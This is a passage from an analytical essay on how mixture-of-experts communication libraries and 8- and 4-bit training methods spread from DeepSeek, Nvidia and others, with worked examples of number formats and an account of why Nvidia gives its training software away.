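Google published the method in *GShard* in June 2020, but developers who used GPUs could not run it. In *FastMoE*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) complained that the only suitable system depended on Google's chips and software and was closed to the public. In March 2021, they released a free version for PyTorch that could also be added to Megatron-LM. This quick release does not mean that outsiders could match Google by then. Ten months later, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) noted that FastMoE still had no published results from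 a complete large-scale training run.

Microsoft built more capable tools. DeepSpeed combined expert parallelism with ZeRO and tensor parallelism, and Microsoft used it to train a 10-billion-parameter translation model covering 50 languages. Its researchers also wrote Tutel, which made MoE training up to 40% faster than with the open framework Fairseq alone. *Tutel* (2022) came out in June, but *DeepSpeed-MoE* had already reported this speed-up that January, so measuring lags from paper dates can overstate how long users waited for code.

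Nvidia's framework followed in 2024. Nvidia's *Releases* for Megatron-LM list an all-to-all token dispatcher in version 0.6 of Megatron Core, and Nvidia announced that version 0.7 could drop surplus tokens "as used in GShard". By then GPU users had had several open implementations to choose from for more than two years, so Nvidia's delay had not kept the method from them.

### How DeepSeek's library became part of Nvidia's software

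DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, whose NVLink connections within a server were about four times as fast as the network between servers. The company's engineers wrote their own software for exchanging data between chips and designed the model's router to suit it. DeepSeek's *DeepEP* library has routines for passing data between NVLink and the slower network, which match V3's limits on which groups of experts a token can use, according to its documentation.

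DeepSeek described the model in December 2024 and released DeepEP two months later. It published five code repositories that week, according to Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025). In its *open infra index* (2025), DeepSeek said the code was part of its working online service and that sharing it would speed up progress for everyone. It also called DeepEP the first open-source communication library for expert parallelism. FastMoE, DeepSpeed and Tutel had offered expert parallelism earlier, but DeepEP was a specialised library that let GPUs start transfers to one another directly instead of waiting for a server's main processor to do it.

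Nvidia added DeepEP to Megatron Core in May 2025, three months after DeepEP's release, according to the framework's user guide, *Mixture of Experts*. HybridEP followed in November. Nvidia released it as a branch of DeepSeek's repository and described it in *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel*. In the test reported there, DeepSeek-V3 trained 14% faster with HybridEP than with DeepEP on a system from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell family, which includes the GB200.

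Most training software already relies on NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between GPUs. In *NCCL EP*, Goldman, Boker and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia adapted DeepEP's routines for running models and HybridEP's routines for training them, and put both on top of NCCL behind a single set of commands. The team argued that the separate libraries had forced customers to maintain several communication systems side by side. The speed results they emphasised are for running finished models, so the paper is better evidence of how Nvidia packages such methods than of faster training.

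DeepSeek also benefited from Nvidia's work. The first version of DeepEP used a different Nvidia library, but DeepSeek rebuilt the second on NCCL and thanked Nvidia's engineers for their help. For training a model like V3, DeepSeek reports that the new version needs only four to six of a GPU's processor blocks, down from 24, and runs at least as fast. That leaves more of each chip free for the model's calculations.

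| Date | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Google's GShard paper | |
| March 2021 | FastMoE, open code for GPUs | 9 months after GShard |
| January 2022 | *DeepSpeed-MoE* paper | 19 months after GShard |
| June 2022 | *Tutel* paper | 24 months after GShard |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek's DeepEP | 2 months after the DeepSeek-V3 report |
| May 2025 | DeepEP in Megatron Core | 3 months after DeepEP |
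| November 2025 | HybridEP in Megatron Core | 9 months after DeepEP |
| March 2026 | *NCCL EP* paper | 13 months after DeepEP |

Other companies also adopted DeepEP. Tencent and Ant Group wrote improved versions. Engineers from Tencent and the social-media company Xiaohongshu contributed code for DeepSeek-V3 to Megatron Core, and Nvidia thanked them by name. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, has its own library for the same exchanges, and DeepEP has an experimental branch that uses it. The Chinese chip company Moore Threads has adapted DeepEP to its own processors. vLLM, a free program for running models, also uses DeepEP's routines. Once DeepSeek had released the code, neither it nor Nvidia could have limited the method to Nvidia's customers.

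This record supports the premise that the tooling ecosystem spreads important methods, but only for published ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic has a better way to handle these exchanges, it would not appear in the table.

Better hardware has made a secret all-to-all routine less valuable. On H100s spread over many servers, the standard exchange takes 40 to 60% of the time, so removing the wait entirely could roughly double the speed. In three Nvidia comparisons on Grace Blackwell, replacing the standard routine with HybridEP sped up training by 5 to 10%, so a lab that kept such an improvement to itself would have gained little over rivals with those chips.

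### Nvidia's guide to training MoE models

The Megatron Core paper, which Nvidia published in March 2026, collects what the company's engineers had learned about training such models and groups the difficulties into three "walls". The memory wall comes from storing every expert, the communication wall from the all-to-all traffic, and the compute efficiency wall from the many small operations that MoE layers require. In Nvidia's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense Llama 3 405B but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of DeepSeek-V3's remaining time went to routing and sorting tokens and to waiting for the server's main processor to issue the next instruction.

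The bottlenecks interact, so a list of good methods doesn't tell you how to combine them. For example, overlapping traffic with computation needs spare memory. Storing activations in 8-bit FP8 instead of BF16 frees some memory, but it also speeds up the arithmetic so much that the main processor may no longer keep up.

The paper shows this in a case study of DeepSeek-V3 on two kinds of hardware, and publishes the settings for both.

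| | GB200 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 | 1,024 |
| Memory per chip | 192 GB | 80 GB |
| Chips sharing each attention layer | 1 | 2 |
| Pipeline stages | 4 | 8 |
| Chips sharing the experts | 64 | 64 |
| Software for the exchanges | HybridEP | DeepEP |
| Traffic overlapped with computation | no | yes |
| Trillion operations a second, per chip | 1,048 | 368 |

On H100s, 64 chips fill eight servers, so most of the tuning went into overlapping network traffic with computation. On GB200s the traffic stays on NVLink, so the engineers could leave out the overlap. The main bottleneck there was the server's processor, and they reduced its load by recording fixed sequences of GPU instructions and replaying them. The newer GB300 reached 1,233 trillion operations a second per chip. In all these tests the engineers forced the router to spread tokens evenly, which a real run cannot fully achieve,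 so actual training would probably be somewhat slower. They acknowledge that better settings may exist, because there are too many combinations to try.

At the GB300's speed, 256 chips would process 1.2 million tokens a second. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on 10 trillion tokens would then take about 96 days and 590,000 chip-hours, or $2.3 million at the invented price of $4 an hour used earlier. The same run on H100s would take almost two million chip-hours. A well-funded start-up could afford the GB300 run, but a typical university group could not. These figures leave out experiments, failed runs and later training phases.

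Another technique in the package, Parallel Folding, lowers the number of chips a developer needs to begin. Earlier frameworks required developers to divide the chips in the same basic way for the attention and expert parts of a layer. A developer who wanted to split long texts into eight parts and the experts into eight groups therefore needed at least 64 chips. With Parallel Folding, the developer can divide the same eight chips one way for attention and another way for the experts. This makes smaller MoE experiments possible on a single eight-GPU server, though a huge model still won't fit on one.

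The package also contains algorithmic methods, including LatentMoE, which Nvidia's researchers developed. It compresses each token before dispatch and expands the result after the combine step. Compressing by a factor of four cuts the traffic to a quarter, or lets each token use four times as many experts for the same traffic. In tests on models of up to 95 billion parameters, the version with more experts was more accurate than an ordinary MoE model for the same number of operations. Nvidia uses LatentMoE in its own Nemotron 3 models, and anyone else can turn it on with one setting. Megatron Core also offers a method from DeepSeek's researchers that balances the experts without a penalty in the training objective. Both are evidence that vendors spread algorithmic methods as well as systems methods, but they do not show how many algorithmic methods the labs withhold.

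### What a new user gets and what is still missing

Nvidia advertises that developers can benefit from its latest research "by simply upgrading" to the newest Megatron Core. For some methods this is nearly true. A user who has installed the libraries can turn on DeepEP with two settings and switch to HybridEP by changing one word. The user guide recommends further settings that help in almost all cases and provides tested configurations for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mixtral models. Other tools convert trained models to Hugging Face's format, or turn an existing dense model into an MoE model so training doesn't have to start from scratch.

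Nvidia has also made the method cheaper to learn. One setting simulates a large cluster on a single GPU, so a developer can check whether a layout fits in memory before renting the cluster. The user guide explains how to choose a layout, measure where training time is spent and fix the largest delay. Much of this work is already done for a model and cluster like those in the case study.

For anything else, an engineer still has to do the work. Each fix tends to expose another bottleneck, which the engineer must recognise from a timeline of thousands of small operations. Even Ai2's experienced engineers ended up writing their own system. The guide also covers training speed far more than learning. It can help a developer run DeepSeek-V3's architecture efficiently, but it does not supply the training data or guarantee that a new model will learn well.

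Developers who prefer not to use Megatron can use DeepEP through TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training framework. TorchTitan's developers made DeepSeek-V3's pretraining up to 41% faster by combining DeepEP with an 8-bit number format. Nebius worked with them on a recipe for its customers, which suggests that small developers may increasingly get such settings with the chips they rent.

Expert parallelism still needs fast links, which no software setting can supply. DeepEP requires Nvidia H100-generation chips or compatible newer ones, with NVLink inside each server and a network that lets GPUs write directly into the memory of other servers. DeepSeek has tested it fully only on InfiniBand. A compute-poor actor can rent such a cluster, but a collection of gaming GPUs on ordinary office connections would be far too slow for a model like DeepSeek-V3. If the network carried 1 GB a second per chip,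 the 462 MB dispatch would take almost half a second, and each batch of tokens needs 232 such exchanges.

Some developers are trying to relax these requirements. UCCL-EP, a community version of DeepEP, runs on mixtures of Nvidia and AMD chips and on several kinds of network hardware, including Amazon's. HybridEP has routines for servers without NVLink. Both let more clusters run the method, but the data still has to travel over the cluster's existing links.

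## Low-precision training, a method built into the chip

Low-precision training is faster only on chips with circuits that multiply 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, whereas developers can write software for expert parallelism without a chip designer's help. Nvidia added 8-bit circuits to its data-centre GPUs in 2022 and announced 4-bit ones in 2024. If chip support were enough to spread a method, developers should have adopted both formats soon after they could buy the chips.

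### Range and precision

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits select a power of two, and the mantissa bits select one of several evenly spaced steps between that power and the next. More exponent bits widen a format's range, and more mantissa bits increase its precision.

*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the chip companies Nvidia, Arm and Intel, proposed two 8-bit formats. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and E5M2 has five and two. The table compares them with BF16 and with E2M1, a 4-bit format.

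| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | π rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3.140625 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 3 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 3.25 |
| FP4, E2M1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

E4M3 can represent only seven values from 256 upwards: 256, 288, 320, 352, 384, 416 and 448. Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for parameters and activations, and E5M2 for gradients, which often need more range.

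A framework converts only part of the training run to 8 bits. Chips spend much of their time multiplying matrices, so the framework rounds the inputs to those multiplications, and the chip adds up the products in a longer format. The framework also keeps the 32-bit copy of each parameter.

Many of the numbers in a model fall outside the range of an 8-bit format. A gradient of 10⁻⁷, for example, is smaller than any positive E5M2 value and would become zero. The framework therefore divides each group of numbers by a scale before rounding:

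S = largest absolute value in the group ÷ largest value in the format

Q(x) = round(x ÷ S)

After the multiplication, the chip or software multiplies the result by the scales to undo the division. A single scale for the whole model is not always enough. When Micikevicius and colleagues converted most of an already trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to E4M3 with one common setting, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

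With suitable scaling factors, models of up to 175 billion parameters trained about as well in FP8 as in 16 bits. At 22 billion parameters, perplexity was 7.24 in FP8 and 7.21 in 16 bits. But the experiments only simulated FP8, by rounding numbers to 8-bit values and then calculating in 16 bits, so they tested accuracy and could not measure speed.

### What an outlier does to its neighbours

A scale can cover a whole matrix or a small block of it. Small blocks matter most at 4 bits, because the E2M1 format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Suppose eight numbers have to be rounded. The largest of the first four is 0.42, and the last four include an outlier of 12. If all eight share a scale, it is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. Dividing 0.42 by 2 gives 0.21, which rounds to zero, as do the other small numbers. If each half has its own scale, the first half's is 0.42 ÷ 6 = 0.07, and its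 numbers survive.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 | −0.40 | 0.25 | 12 |
| One scale for all eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| One scale for each four | 0.105 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The outlier still makes its three neighbours round to zero, but smaller blocks limit how many values it can affect. The same outlier would do little harm in E4M3, because the format's largest value is more than 200,000 times its smallest positive one. Large models do produce some outliers extreme enough to cause trouble even in E4M3.

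Smaller blocks need more scales, which take up memory and computing time. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware standards, settled on a compromise called microscaling. Each block of 32 numbers shares one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. The standard covers several formats, including 8-bit MXFP8 and 4-bit MXFP4. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, apply these scales in hardware.

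### Why FP8 needed DeepSeek's recipe

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can multiply FP8 numbers at twice its peak BF16 speed. Nvidia also offers Transformer Engine, a free library that chooses the scales, rounds the numbers and runs the multiplications for developers. *FP8-LM* (2023) described another way to train in FP8. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had released a large open model trained in FP8 before DeepSeek-V3. That model came out in December 2024, 27 months after the two FP8 formats were proposed.

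The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that gives every 128 consecutive activations and every 128 × 128 block of parameters their own scale, calculated from current values. Earlier frameworks typically used one scale for each matrix and estimated it from the largest values in previous steps. Because small blocks need less range, DeepSeek could use the more precise E4M3 format even for gradients.

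DeepSeek also had to work around a weakness in the Hopper chip. Multiplying matrices means adding up thousands of products, and in FP8 mode Hopper kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached almost 2%. DeepSeek's code moved the partial total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products. It applied the block scales at the same point, so scaling added less computation.

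The engineers left the most sensitive parts of the model in BF16 or 32 bits, including attention, the router and the output layer. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result. FP8 also halves the traffic from sending tokens to their experts. The 462 MB dispatch in the earlier example would shrink to about 231 MB, though DeepSeek sent the experts' results back in BF16.

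*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) took DeepSeek's custom code as evidence that earlier FP8 methods had not been economically viable, and noted that none had used scales for groups as small as 128. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company training a very large model might write its own code to remove even a modest risk.

DeepSeek asked chip makers for hardware that adds numbers more precisely and handles small blocks of numbers directly. Nvidia had already announced block support for Blackwell, so that feature was not a response to DeepSeek. But Nvidia did add DeepSeek's block sizes to Transformer Engine, where other developers can use them without writing low-level code.

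### How NVFP4 stores a number

Blackwell also supports NVFP4, Nvidia's own 4-bit format, which the company introduced in June 2025 for running finished models. That September, Nvidia published a method for training with it in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Both NVFP4 and MXFP4 store each number in E2M1, but their scales differ.

NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers instead of MXFP4's 32, and stores each block's scale in E4M3 instead of as a power of two. E4M3 gives finer scales but has less range, so a second, 32-bit scale for the whole matrix shifts the block scales into range. With 8 bits of scale for every 16 numbers, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

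The eight numbers above show how this works, with blocks of four for brevity. The largest number in the matrix is 12, so the framework calculates

matrix factor = 6 × 448 ÷ 12 = 224

where 6 is the largest E2M1 value and 448 the largest E4M3 value. The ideal scale for the first block is 0.07. Multiplied by 224 it becomes 15.68, which E4M3 rounds to 16, so the scale the chip actually uses is 16 ÷ 224 ≈ 0.0714. The second block's scale is 2 × 224 = 448, exactly the largest value that E4M3 can store. MXFP4 would have to round the first block's scale up from 0.07 to the next power of two, 0.125.

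| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Scale of 0.125, as in MXFP4 | 0.125 | −0.188 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Scale of 0.0714, as in NVFP4 | 0.107 | −0.214 | 0.286 | 0.429 |

With the coarser scale, the block's largest number maps to 3 instead of 6, so the values 4 and 6 go unused. The total error is about three times as large.

### The recipe for training in 4 bits

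Although NVFP4 is a better format, training diverged when Nvidia's researchers converted every linear layer (the layers that multiply activations by a matrix of parameters) to it without further precautions. The loss stopped falling and began to climb. The researchers' recipe for avoiding this has four parts.

The method keeps about 15% of the linear layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network, where rounding does the most harm. Attention, the embeddings that turn tokens into numbers, and the output layer also stay in BF16 or 32-bit precision.

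To deal with outliers, the recipe uses random Hadamard transforms. A Hadamard matrix H contains only 1 and −1, apart from a constant factor, and multiplying a block by it spreads each number over the whole block. A four-number transform, for instance, turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which suits a shared scale much better. Flipping some signs at random makes it less likely that an unlucky pattern of outliers survives. The transform does not change the answer, apart from rounding, because the framework applies it to both matrices and the two cancel out:

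(AH)(HᵀB) = AB

Nvidia uses blocks of 16 and applies the transform only when calculating the gradients of the parameters.

The third part, two-dimensional scaling, rounds each parameter to the same value in both halves of a training step. A chip reads a parameter matrix along its rows to process text and along its columns to compute gradients. If the blocks follow the direction of reading, one parameter can round to two different values, and the gradients then belong to a slightly different model from the one that made the predictions. Using one scale for each 16 × 16 square of parameters prevents this.

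Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients from always being rounded to 0. A scaled gradient of 0.1 would normally round to 0. With stochastic rounding, it becomes 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.1. Nvidia uses this only for gradients. In a 1.2-billion-parameter test, applying it to activations or parameters made training diverge, probably because each rounding error is larger than with ordinary rounding.

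### Tests on 10 and 25 trillion tokens

Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with this recipe and compared it with an FP8 version that used DeepSeek's block sizes. Its loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of training and slightly over 1.5% higher by the end. The two models' test scores differed little, except in programming.

| Test (accuracy, %) | FP8 | NVFP4 |
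|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| Programming, average of two tests | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense, average of five tests | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The researchers suspected that noise explained the lower programming score. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training removed most of the loss gap. Switching only the calculations that process text, not those for gradients, cut the gap to 0.5%, with about 6% of the total computation done in higher precision.

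They compared NVFP4 with MXFP4 on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Relative to BF16, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. Since the two formats have the same peak speed, that would add about a third to the training cost.

Some of the most useful findings appeared only at large scale. Random signs and the size of the Hadamard matrix made a visible difference in the 12-billion-parameter model, but not in the 1.2-billion-parameter one. A full run of the larger model takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost about $0.9 million on B300s running at 40% of their BF16 peak, at a hypothetical $4 per GPU-hour. Anyone can now read the results for free, which supports the premise that copying a packaged method is far cheaper than developing it.

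*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a much larger test, in which Nvidia pre-trained a mixture-of-experts model in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. Nvidia kept the last 15% of the network and the attention layers in BF16, and used MXFP8 for one type of layer in which NVFP4 had rounded too many small values to zero. It took the low-level code from the public version of Transformer Engine and has released the training recipe along with the model.

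Training remained stable, but the engineers noticed that a growing share of parameters had gradients of exactly zero, reaching 7% by the end. To find the cause, they trained a smaller Nemotron model in both formats. After a trillion tokens, the NVFP4 version had about three times as many zero gradients as the BF16 version. When they switched a partly trained model back to BF16, the number returned to normal. The finished model still outscored other open models of similar size, but those models also differ from it in data and design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number format.

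### The recipe is still changing

A team from Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and the software company Red Hat compared several recipes on two Nemotron models in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026). Its best recipe, Mosaic, drops two of the four parts of Nvidia's original recipe, scaling parameters in rows instead of squares and replacing stochastic rounding with MS-EDEN, a method from the Austrian group. Like stochastic rounding, MS-EDEN is right on average, but it makes smaller errors. Mosaic also uses larger Hadamard transforms and chooses between two possible scales for each block of parameters or activations.

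After training on a trillion tokens, Mosaic's loss was 0.81% above BF16's on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, a gap 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. On a dense model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was just under 1.2%, which was 0.24 points smaller than with Nvidia's recipe. Repeated runs differed by less than 0.1%, so the improvements are probably real. The effect on test scores is less clear, because the differences exceeded the noise in only two of twelve comparisons, both in Mosaic's favour.

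Even Mosaic needed some layers in higher precision. When every linear layer of the 8-billion-parameter model was in NVFP4, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. Short tests could also mislead, because weaker recipes often led at first and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

That makes it costly for a small developer to adapt the method to a new kind of model. On the same assumptions, a trillion-token run of the mixture-of-experts model would cost about $24,000. Many university groups could afford one such run, but few could afford the dozen or more needed for a thorough comparison. A developer whose model resembles Nemotron can copy the published settings instead.

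### A sixfold peak and a 20% gain

Nvidia's advertised peak speed for NVFP4 on Blackwell Ultra, the version of the chip in the GB300, is three times that of FP8 and six times that of BF16. Real training runs gain much less.

*Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few measurements for a complete system. The team trained this 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model on its first 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, using Megatron-LM, Transformer Engine and the pretraining data of an earlier Nemotron model. Training ran about 20% faster than in BF16. Unlike Nvidia's main recipe, theirs did not exempt the first or last layers from NVFP4, so the precautions a model needs seem to depend on its design.

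A simple formula shows how a large peak can produce a small gain. If a fraction f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

With s = 4, the ratio of NVFP4 to BF16 speed on the GB200, speeding up only 22% of the original running time would give a 20% gain. The rest of the time goes to attention, communication and other work that stays in higher precision, and rounding and scaling add time. Larger models may gain more. For Llama 3 405B, where matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time, making all of it four times as fast would roughly double the overall speed.

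FP8 has delivered a similar or larger gain with less risk. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) describes how a group at Tsinghua University trained a 2-billion-parameter model on RTX 5090 gaming GPUs. Training was 1.36 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. The group estimated that FP8's slightly higher loss was equivalent to wasting 2% of the compute, which left a net speedup of 1.34 times.

The same calculation looks worse for NVFP4. In Nvidia's comparison with MXFP4, lowering the loss by about one percentage point took 36% more tokens. At that rate, closing Mosaic's 0.81% gap to BF16 would take nearly 30% more tokens, which would more than cancel a 20% gain in speed. This estimate is very rough, because it combines results from three models and ignores the option of finishing training in higher precision. A developer who cares about test scores may also find the gap unimportant. Still, the estimate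 suggests that a cautious developer without Nvidia's engineers has good reason to stay with FP8 for now.

### Who trains in 8 and 4 bits

New number formats have spread slowly in the past. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that two earlier 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, were each used in half of notable new models after about three years and became the default within five. On that pattern, FP8 would become standard around 2028. However, Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 models. Many prominent recent models are missing because their developers did not disclose the format, and early adopters tend to be among the largest users of compute, so the figures may understate how quickly FP8 has spread.

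Two papers from September 2025 differ on how common FP8 training was. Nvidia's NVFP4 paper called it widely adopted. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *INFIR2* that BF16 was still the usual choice, and that the lack of a complete open recipe had held FP8 back. DeepSeek had published its method and its multiplication code, but not the full process for training a model with them. Both accounts can be true if large developers switched first. Each group also had an interest in its own account, since Nvidia sells the chips and Wang's team, based mainly at universities in Hong Kong, was offering the missing recipe.

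To test it, Wang and colleagues continued training two existing Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 160 billion tokens. On the smaller model, the FP8 and BF16 loss curves were almost identical. FP8 cut training time by up to 22%.

Luo and colleagues went further and trained their model from scratch, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used Megatron Core, Transformer Engine and DeepSeek's block sizes, and put the computing cost of the final run at $6,900, excluding experiments, failed runs and salaries. By August 2026, almost four years after the FP8 formats were proposed, a small academic group could therefore train in FP8 without inventing a method. It still needed good engineers, because FP8 sped up most of the network but not the output layer, which then slowed the pipeline. The group had to divide the layers unevenly between chips and change how Megatron Core distributed the optimizer's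 data. It trained in FP8 although the RTX 5090 also has 4-bit circuits with four times the peak speed of its FP8 ones.

Outside Nvidia, developers have mostly used 4-bit numbers after pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding the experts' parameters to 4 bits in the later phases of training, so the model learns to tolerate the loss of precision. The calculations that produce gradients still run in FP8, so the main benefit is that the trained model is cheaper to run. In July 2026 LMSYS (2026), the group behind the free software SGLang, published a recipe for reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by attempting tasks. The recipe uses NVFP4 for the experts and keeps more sensitive parts in higher precision. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *cursor composer 2 report deep dive*, the coding-tool company Cursor devised its own variant of NVFP4 to train a model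 with about a trillion parameters.

Researchers can study 4-bit training on chips that have no 4-bit circuits, but they have to simulate the format in software. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extends NVFP4 to attention and the optimizer in a billion-parameter model, did this on A800s, an older chip. The simulation was so slow that the 4-bit run used twice as many servers as the BF16 run.

Chip support alone does not seem to have spread FP8. Developers had the circuits and a free library for about two years before DeepSeek published a recipe that worked for a large open model. Nvidia shortened that delay for NVFP4 by publishing its own training recipe three months after it introduced the format. A year later, though, most of the public evidence of 4-bit pretraining at scale still came from Nvidia.

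If DeepSeek had kept its FP8 recipe secret, it would probably have slowed other developers for a time. Even Nvidia used DeepSeek's block sizes for the FP8 model in its NVFP4 paper. But in June 2025, six months after DeepSeek's report, Nvidia's researchers published a recipe for MXFP8, a format whose small blocks Blackwell chips support in hardware. Developers with Blackwell chips might therefore have waited only about half a year longer. Those with Hopper chips, which lack that support, would have had to find DeepSeek's workaround themselves.

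## Why Nvidia publishes training methods

Nvidia charges nothing for Megatron Core, Transformer Engine or its 4-bit training recipe, and earns its money from chips and the systems that contain them. The software complements the chips, so people want more chips when the software becomes cheaper or better.

### How free software raises chip profits

Suppose a chip costs a vendor $20,000 to make, and four developers are each considering buying 1,000. A chip's value to a developer rises in proportion to utilisation, because higher utilisation means more training. The table gives invented values for one chip.

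| Utilisation | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $60,000 | $45,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| 40%, with better software | $80,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 | $32,000 |

At 30% utilisation, the vendor's most profitable price is $45,000. A and B buy, for a profit of 2,000 × $25,000, or $50 million. The vendor then releases free software that raises utilisation to 40%. At the old price C buys as well, and the profit rises to $75 million. The vendor can also raise the price to $48,000 without losing C, which brings the profit to $84 million. The free software therefore adds $34 million to the vendor's profit, minus the cost of writing it. The gain would be much smaller if the software ran equally well on a rival's chips, because competition would hold prices down.

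A frontier lab with no chips to sell would earn nothing by publishing the same software and would lower its rivals' costs, so it would do better to keep the software private. Google both trains frontier models and makes chips, so it has some reason to publish and some reason not to. It gives away JAX and MaxText but keeps much of how it trains its Gemini models secret.

Nvidia needs only a small increase in sales to recover the cost of developing and publishing training methods. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. At that rate it earns about $346 billion a year before research and other operating costs. A hypothetical $2 billion-a-year research programme would pay for itself if it raised sales by 0.6%.

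### The company's reasons

In public, Nvidia tends to stress other people's needs. Kari Briski, its vice president of generative AI, told Reuters in a statement that "every company and every country needs accessible frontier open models" (*Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026). Bryan Catanzaro said more bluntly in the Interconnects interview that Nvidia's investment in Nemotron, its family of open models, was a business decision, even if it might feel good to call the company charitable.

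One reason is that a new circuit is of little value to customers until they know how to use it. Since its Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia has built GPUs that can save time on sparse matrices, in which many of the numbers are zero, but Catanzaro thinks developers still don't use this feature enough. Nvidia gave developers more help with 4-bit arithmetic by training its own large models in NVFP4 and publishing the recipe. Of the roughly 500 people who worked on Nemotron in January 2026, a good share dealt with systems problems such as 4-bit training. The comparison between the two features is suggestive at best, since sparse training may be harder to make work.

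Tested software also lowers the buyer's risk. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50–60 billion and said nobody would risk that much without confidence that the project would succeed.

Nvidia also needs to know what to build next. Number formats and mixture-of-experts designs affect which circuits and network links a future chip should have, and the company has to choose these long before anyone trains on the chip. Customers can provide only some of the information it needs. Catanzaro gave the example of Meta, which tries to help but can tell Nvidia only so much, because the relevant findings are expensive to obtain and companies guard them closely. Nvidia therefore does its own research to rediscover what the labs keep secret. This does not explain why it publishes the results,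 because it could learn nearly as much from models it kept private.

Publication makes more sense as a way to keep researchers on CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's GPUs. A method written and tuned in CUDA needs further work before it runs well on a rival's chip. Nvidia has courted researchers for 20 years. In 2006 its chief scientist visited Berkeley, where Catanzaro was a graduate student, to promote CUDA. Catanzaro spent about 15 minutes moving part of a machine-learning program to it, and the code ran about 200 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Megatron began partly as a response to other companies that, according to Catanzaro, had claimed in 2017 that transformers could not be built with Nvidia.

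Lambert suggested that open research on CUDA gives Nvidia an advantage over AMD. Catanzaro denied trying to prevent competition but called Nvidia "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community". The advantage is real but limited, since DeepEP also has versions for AMD and Moore Threads chips.

Finally, free software may help Nvidia depend less on a few large buyers. Three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the six months to July 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). A direct customer can be a manufacturer that assembles servers for someone else, so these shares don't show who uses the chips.

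Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Such buyers have alternatives to Nvidia. Google develops its own processors with Broadcom, and AMD has signed deals worth billions of dollars with AI labs and cloud operators, according to 鲍's article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

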